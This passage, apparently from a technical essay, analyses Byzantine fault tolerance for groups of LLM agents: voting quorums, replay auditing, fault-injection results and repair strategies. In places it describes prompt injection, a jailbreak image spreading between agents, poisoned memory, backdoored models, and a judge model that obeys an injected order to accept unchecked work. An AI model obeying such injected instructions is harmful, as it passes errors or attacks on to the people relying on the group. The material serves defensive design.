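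Jo then added more lying evaluators to the eight honest ones. The system chose the right answer with up to six liars and failed with seven, which matches the theory. With these scores, the geometric median was only slightly better than a plain average, which would have worked with up to five liars because the honest evaluators rated the lie so much lower than the best answer. The median would matter more if honest scores were closer together.

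In a separate test on 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs was right 71 per cent of the time. Jo compares this with 64 per cent for a two-thirds vote on one leader's proposal and 50 per cent for a majority vote. But the two voting figures are for simulated worst cases, in which the leader always proposes the lowest-ranked answer that could still pass, so an ordinary vote might do better.

Lee and colleagues call DecentLLMs brittle when scores vary widely. Jo agrees that liars have more influence when honest evaluators disagree, and suggests that evaluators could discuss their scores to reduce that disagreement. But discussion could also lead evaluators to make the same mistake, which the median cannot correct.

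### Proving a fault by replay

None of these methods produces proof that an agent broke the rules. PeerReview, an older system for finding faulty machines in distributed systems, does. Each machine keeps a log of the signed messages it has sent and received. An auditor runs its own copy of the program on the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the ones the machine signed. If they differ, the log is the proof, and anyone else can repeat the check.

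In *The Fault Detection Problem*, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov work out which faults such evidence can expose. In their example, two machines, F and H, should each send D a number from 1 to 10. D adds the numbers and sends the total to K. If K receives 23, at least one of the three machines is faulty, but K cannot tell which. If D can produce a signed message from F containing the number 18, the fault is F's.

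One classification divides all faults into four classes. Some faults can't be detected because the messages they leave are consistent with every machine having worked correctly. Others leave evidence that something went wrong, but not enough to show that the suspected machines were at fault. Only the remaining two classes, commission faults (wrong messages) and omission faults (missing messages), can be detected.

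An omission is harder to establish because a missing message may only be late. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov therefore allow a detector to suspect a correct machine, but only temporarily. Detection also takes extra messages. The number of extra messages for each message of the original program grows in proportion to the number of machines, or to the square of that number if all the correct machines must also agree on who is guilty of an omission.

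The method works well for some agent failures. Conflicting votes signed by the same harness prove a commission fault, just as they prove fraud in Basilic. If a harness announces a decision that the votes in its log do not support, replaying the count reveals the mismatch.

Replay is much less useful for checking the model's answers. Under the definition Haeberlen and Kuznetsov use, a correct machine's current state and input determine its next output. But a language model that samples its words can give different outputs for the same input, so an auditor who treated every different answer on replay as a fault would accuse many working agents.

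Logging the random seed helps if the operator runs the model on its own machines and can repeat its calculations exactly. A commercial provider may not allow exact replay, and may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. Even exact replay would not expose a hallucination, because the auditor's copy would produce the same false answer from the same input. Replay would also reproduce a hijacked vote if the log contained the injected instruction, so the auditor would have to find the instruction by reading the log.

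A better approach is to treat the model's answer as an input to the harness. The harness is ordinary software, so an auditor can replay it and check that it signed the answer the model gave and sent everyone the same copy. A compromised harness could still write a false answer into the log and blame the model, but an auditor could detect this if the provider signed each answer together with a fingerprint of the prompt. The auditor could then tell a harness that lied from a model that was wrong, but not whether the model made a mistake or an attacker manipulated it.

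Repeated runs of the model can provide statistical evidence. Suppose an auditor reruns a model many times on each of 20 past decisions and finds that it votes "approve" only 1 per cent of the time on each. If the agent had signed "approve" on one of the 20, that would be unremarkable, since it would happen by chance in about one audit in six. Five approvals would happen by chance about once in 700,000 audits, so somebody should investigate the agent. But five approvals would not prove malice, because an unannounced change to the model, or a document missing from the logged prompt, could have the same effect.

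### Which faults agents absorb on their own

A group of agents can sometimes recover from a fault without identifying its cause. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by injecting 15 kinds of fault into three existing systems. MetaGPT writes code through a sequence of specialised agents. Table-Critic answers questions about tables and has a judge that can send an answer back for correction. In Camel, two agents take the roles of user and assistant to shop on a simulated website. Each system ran once with GPT-5 and once with DeepSeek-V3, neither of which is a current frontier model.

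The table gives the share of tasks a system still solved after the fault, out of those it solved without the fault. Ranges cover the two models, and a dash means the fault did not apply or its figure was not reported separately.

| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, circular or misdirected messages | Over 93% | – | – |
| Lost information | Over 90% | – | About 67% |
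| Plan that cannot work | 44–56% | Over 89% | – |
| Hallucinated facts | 23–45% | – | – |
| Confused role instructions | 24–32% | 79–91% | 61–70% |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% | – |
| Order to trust another agent, plus errors from that agent | 0% | 6–71% | 0% |

MetaGPT and Table-Critic also recovered from most malformed tool calls, which produce an error message and prompt a retry. Duplicate messages did little harm because MetaGPT's ordinary code filters them out. Both faults can be detected without understanding what a message means, but false statements can't. MetaGPT failed on more than half of the tasks that contained false statements.

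Jia and colleagues injected a hallucination by having another model rewrite an agent's message to replace facts with plausible falsehoods and remove words such as "likely". An attacker who controlled the agent might have made the same changes. The receiving agents had no way to tell such a lie from an honest error, so the result applies equally to both.

The design of the system affected recovery as much as the model did. MetaGPT passes work from one agent to the next, so one bad plan spoils all the later work, whereas Table-Critic's judge can send work back. But MetaGPT also keeps a shared record of all messages, which GPT-5 used to compare false statements with the original task. This helps explain why GPT-5 recovered from 45 per cent of the hallucinations and DeepSeek-V3 from 23 per cent.

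Some of the failures may have nothing to do with the faults. Each system attempted each task only once per fault, so it could have failed by chance on a task that it solves only some of the time. This matters most for Camel, which solved 33 to 38 per cent of its tasks even without faults.

In the experiment in the last row of the table, Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept another agent's work without checking it, then put errors into that work. With GPT-5, the judge usually obeyed, and the system kept only 6 per cent of its successes. With DeepSeek-V3, the judge often ignored the instruction, and the system kept 71 per cent. SAC and DecentLLMs could fail in the same way, since both depend on a model giving low scores to peers' bad answers. A harness can reduce this risk by running whatever checks it can in ordinary code, because an instruction to the model does not turn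 those checks off.

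## What is lost and what is kept when every failure is called Byzantine

Since an agent's peers can rarely tell why it gave a wrong answer, a designer might treat any agent that stalls, errs or lies as Byzantine. The group would then have 3f + 1 members, and a decision would need 2f + 1 votes. This is safe as long as no more than f agents fail at once. But it costs more to run, gives operators less information about each failure, and can lead them to the wrong repair.

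### What a single limit costs

The most obvious drawback of calling every failure Byzantine is that the group needs more agents. In the earlier example, it needed eight members with separate limits, ten under Basilic's rule and 16 when every mistaken approver counted as Byzantine. Much of the increase guards against equivocation, which a sound harness already prevents. A cautious designer may still want protection against a stolen key or a bug that makes a harness sign twice, but extra agents help only if the theft or bug affects a few agents at a time.

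A single limit on the number of faulty agents also merges two risks: that the group makes a wrong decision and that it makes none. Suppose four agents vote on a bad change with a quorum of three, and each wrongly approves 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least two agents are wrong in about 1.4 per cent of votes, which exceeds a limit of one. In nearly all of these votes, exactly two approve and the group decides nothing. Three or more approve, and the bad change passes, in only about 0.05 per cent of all votes.

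Three agents with a quorum of two exceed the limit in about 0.7 per cent of votes, half as often as four agents do, but they then approve the bad change every time. As a result, they make 15 times as many bad decisions. If the change would delete backups, bad decisions matter far more than stalled votes. The fourth agent is worth having even if no agent ever equivocates, because it turns most bad decisions into stalls.

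Counting faulty agents ignores how often each one fails. Suppose A answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, and B and C only 70 per cent, again independently. A simple majority is right 88.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking A alone. If right answers are equally often "yes" and "no", the most accurate vote gives an agent with accuracy r a weight proportional to

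ln(r / (1 − r)).

A's weight is then 2.94 and the others have 0.85 each, so A always decides.

That is ideal until an attacker takes over A. With equal votes, B and C can still outvote A when they are both right, but that happens only 49 per cent of the time. This partial protection lowers accuracy by about six points when no agent is compromised. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* bases the weights on the agents' confidence, which a lying agent can falsify. An operator can instead measure each agent's accuracy on questions with known answers, but the weighted vote would still depend on A.

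The label can also encourage false confidence. Agreement alone does not make a decision correct, but requiring a quorum of 2f + 1 votes blocks a bad change if at most f agents vote for it, whatever their reasons. So f must include agents that may be honestly wrong. A designer who calls hallucinations Byzantine but sets f to the number of agents an attacker might control has not counted the honestly mistaken ones. Four agents with f = 1 can withstand one intrusion, but not one intrusion and two honest misreadings of the same policy, because together they can supply the three votes needed to pass a bad change.

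### When a narrower assumption is false

The main argument for accepting these costs is that cheaper assumptions may turn out to be false. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, restates an analysis that he first published in 1992. He defines the coverage of an assumption as the probability that it holds in the real system. If X stands for everything that a proof assumes, then

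P(system works) = P(system works, given X) × P(X) + ε.

The last term, ε, accounts for cases where the system works even though X is false. A perfect proof raises the first factor to 1 but doesn't change P(X), so coverage is an approximate upper limit on the system's dependability. The assumption that agents fail only by crashing has low coverage, whereas the assumption that they may fail in any way is always true.

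Designers also tend to overestimate coverage. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll warns that they dismiss some failures as "not credible" even though these occur far more often than a critical system's requirements allow.

However, Powell does not conclude that the broadest assumption is always best. He compares systems whose components each fail once in five years on average, over a ten-hour mission. In his model, two components are enough to tolerate one crash, but tolerating one arbitrary failure takes four. The two-component system fails if either component does anything other than crash, or if both crash. The four-component system fails if any two of its components fail. His figures give these approximate chances of failure per million missions:

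| Share of failures that are crashes | One component | Two components, assuming crashes | Four components, assuming nothing about failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 228 | 228 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 228 | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 228 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 99.99% | 228 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If fewer than half of all failures are crashes, a two-component system is less reliable than a single component. It is more reliable than the four-component system only if fewer than about one failure in 1,750 is something other than a crash. Agents are far from meeting that condition, since false or premature reports outnumbered missing ones by more than two to one in the Incident-Arena tests.

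A more realistic question for agents is whether to assume that none equivocates. Suppose each agent fails on 5 per cent of questions. A group of three that relies on this assumption stays within its limits more often than a group of four that does not, if fewer than about one failure in 20 involves equivocation. This threshold is much easier to meet than Powell's because agents fail so often that a fourth one adds considerably to the number of failures. Powell concludes that broader assumptions have higher coverage but "not necessarily higher dependability". Staying within the limits is also not the same as avoiding bad decisions, as the four-agent example showed.

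### Attacks that resemble honest disagreement

Separate limits are also risky if an attacker can imitate honest errors, because operators who sort past failures by cause may count attacks as errors and set the limit on malicious agents too low. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well software can recognise such imitations. Agents judged a claim and explained their verdict. The simulated attackers gave the same verdict as most honest agents and cited only real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning.

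Xu and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding and measured its angle from the centre of the honest answers. The median honest answer was 0.53 radians away, and a tenth of honest answers were more than 0.99 away. The median for attacks ranged from 0.58 to 0.85, so many attacks were closer to the centre than some honest answers. A filter with a cut-off of 0.65 let through 90 per cent of the attacks designed to evade it.

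In a larger test, they allowed each filter to reject 5 per cent of honest answers. The embedding filter caught at most 8 per cent of attacks, while a simpler test based on wording caught between 38 and 80 per cent. Requiring a stricter output format reduced the spread of honest answers twenty-fold without bringing the attacks closer to the centre. The variation among honest answers therefore hides attacks partly because the designer has allowed free-form answers.

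An attacker can also exploit honest disagreement without imitating it, as Xu and colleagues found in their own protocol. Eight honest agents split five to three between "insufficient evidence" and "support". Two Byzantine agents voted "support", producing a tie that the published tie-break rule resolved in favor of "support". The protocol required only five matching votes to certify a verdict, so three honest agents and two attackers could certify the honest minority's verdict.

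Xu and colleagues set the quorum at 2f + 1, which is five for f = 2. That is the usual Byzantine quorum for seven agents, but ten agents would usually need seven votes, because any two quorums must share at least three members. Their protocol could use the smaller quorum because it avoids conflicting decisions by giving every honest agent the same set of votes instead. A quorum of seven would have blocked this attack. Their four-line fix, which requires the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote, also blocked it and reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision by at most two percentage points.

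The case also supports the argument that a single worst-case model is easier to verify. Xu and colleagues' protocol can certify an explanation, certify only a verdict, or abort, and the flaw was in the rule for certifying explanations. Thambidurai and Park's hybrid algorithm was also wrong until Lincoln and Rushby corrected it. But designers need to verify a protocol only once, whereas operators must run the extra agents that the worst-case model requires in every vote.

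### When more than f agents fail

Calling every failure Byzantine removes the assumption about how agents fail but keeps the one about how many fail. Powell treats these as separate assumptions, and his reliability figures depend on failures being independent. If one component failure in 1,000 brought down a second component, his four-component system would fail in about 1.2 missions per million instead of 0.3.

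Agents can fail together much more often than that, for example when they all read the same hostile document. Failures can also spread while the system is running. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites a demonstration in which one image, given to one agent, jailbroke more than a million others as agents passed it on. Signatures do not stop this, because each compromised agent sends the attack through its normal channel with a valid key. Using different models may slow the spread.

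Kopetz (2004) argues that a system needs a "never-give-up" strategy for when its assumptions about faults are violated. A harness could stop all irreversible actions if it finds that more than f agents have signed conflicting votes, which proves that more agents are faulty than the group can tolerate. But if three of four agents cast the same wrong vote, there is no such proof, and the result looks like a normal decision. The strategy therefore also has to include checks outside the vote, such as keeping a backup until a person has confirmed the deletion.

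### The wrong repair

Calling every failure Byzantine also gives operators no guidance on repairing an agent. The repairs in the table are not interchangeable, and some would make matters worse if applied to the wrong failure.

| Failure | Suitable repair | A repair that would not work |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or rate limit | Retry after a growing, random delay, or switch provider | Revoking the key removes a working agent |
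| Refusal or abstention | Ask another model or a person | Retrying until the agent answers may produce a guess |
| Hallucination that varies between samples | Sample again and check the answer against a source | Issuing a new key leaves the error rate unchanged |
| Hallucination that recurs | Check against a source and add the correct fact to the context, or replace the model | Retrying returns the same error |
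| Conflicting votes from a harness that samples for each recipient | Make the harness sample once | Replacing the model leaves the fault in the harness |
| Jailbreak | End the conversation and clear the context | Checking the facts misses a harmful answer that is accurate |
| Injected instruction | Clear the context, isolate the text and review the agent's actions | Retrying makes the agent read the instruction again |
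| Poisoned memory | Delete the entry and anything derived from it | Clearing the context fails because the agent reloads the entry |
| Stolen key | Revoke the key and issue a new one | Replacing the model leaves the thief able to sign |
| Backdoored model | Replace the model | Functional tests may pass because the trigger is rare |

A theorem in the survey helps explain why no single safeguard covers the whole table. The survey divides an agent system into layers, such as the model, its memory and its tools, and shows that a control that monitors one layer cannot detect an attack that leaves that layer unchanged. This is nearly true by definition, but it is a useful warning against relying on one control.

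The natural response to a Byzantine agent is to expel it, but this can weaken the group if the agent only made a mistake. Suppose agents A, B, C and D vote with a quorum of three, and each is independently right 95 per cent of the time. A misreads an ambiguous policy and votes for a bad change, which the others reject. The group then expels A and revokes its key.

A good change now needs the votes of B, C and D, so its chance of passing falls from 98.6 to 85.7 per cent. Lowering the quorum to two would solve that problem, but a single equivocator could then cause conflicting decisions. If the operator replaces A with another copy of the same model, the group returns to its original error rate. The policy is still ambiguous, and B may misread it next.

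An attacker can exploit a rule that expels agents for one error. In a group of seven, an attacker who controls two agents is within the Byzantine limit. If the attacker plants a misleading document that causes three honest agents to make one mistake each, the group expels them, and the attacker then controls two of the remaining four.

It is still reasonable to assume the worst at first if the evidence is serious. Conflicting signatures or an unexplained data transfer justify suspending an agent immediately, before anyone knows the cause. A single wrong vote does not justify suspension, but the harness can ask the agent the same question several times in a fresh context with its long-term memory disabled. If the error nearly always returns, the cause is probably the model or the evidence it was given. If the error disappears, the cause may be the old context or the memory, or the original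 vote may have been a chance mistake.

### Whether Byzantine protocols require deterministic agents

The survey claims that Byzantine protocols do not apply to agents, because agents are neither deterministic nor verifiable. This claim rests partly on a proof that the survey credits to Jo and Park. According to the survey, they showed that such agents need new verification methods, which no classical protocol provides.

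Their paper contains no such proof, or any theorem. It describes DecentLLMs, reports experiments, and mentions non-determinism only as a problem for future work on feeding agents' answers into blockchain programs. DecentLLMs even uses a classical Byzantine broadcast protocol to distribute answers from models that sample randomly. The survey also lists the paper twice with different co-authors, which makes one source look like two.

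*Can AI Agents Agree?* says more cautiously that it is unclear how guarantees for deterministic algorithms carry over to agents. He and Yu note that some Byzantine agreement algorithms themselves make random choices to reach a decision. Randomness is a problem only for replication, where the correct processes have to end in the same state.

This problem is older than language models. Zhao observes in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance for Nondeterministic Applications* that all practical applications are non-deterministic to some degree. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) describes several ways to replicate such applications, three of which could work for agents.

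In one approach, the processes agree on the order of requests, execute each request separately, and then broadcast their results so that all of them receive the same list. For example, four agents could each write an answer, and every harness would then apply the same rule to the same four answers. The models can be arbitrarily random, because only the rule has to be deterministic.

Cachin and colleagues' Sieve protocol executes a request first and then compares the processes' outputs. If only a few processes differ, it discards their outputs, and if too many differ, it discards the request. They designed Sieve for programs that diverge only occasionally. It could suit agents that give yes-or-no verdicts, but agents that write prose would differ almost every time, so Sieve would discard nearly every request.

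In the remaining approach, a leader makes the random choices and the other processes check them. With agents, one would draft an answer and the others would approve or reject it. The developers of Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform, implemented Sieve but switched to a leader-based design in 2016.

Cachin and colleagues warn that if every process has the same secret random seed, a faulty process could leak it. An attacker with the seed and the same model could test an injected instruction against the exact words the other agents were about to sample. Even without an attacker, copies of one model with the same seed and input would give the same answer, including any hallucination, so there would be no disagreement that might expose the error.

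The objection about verifiability is stronger, because much of agents' work has no test of external validity. Cachin and colleagues recognise that correct processes may disagree about validity in practice, so they also define a weaker condition, under which at least one correct process must have found the message valid. That is a meaningful check for ordinary software, but for agents it may mean only that one agent outside the attacker's control approved the change, and that agent may have been hallucinating.

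Disagreement does not show that an agent is faulty either. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may be online, authorised and correct yet reason differently from its peers. If a protocol treated every such difference as a Byzantine fault, four correct agents that worded their answers differently could exceed a limit of one fault.
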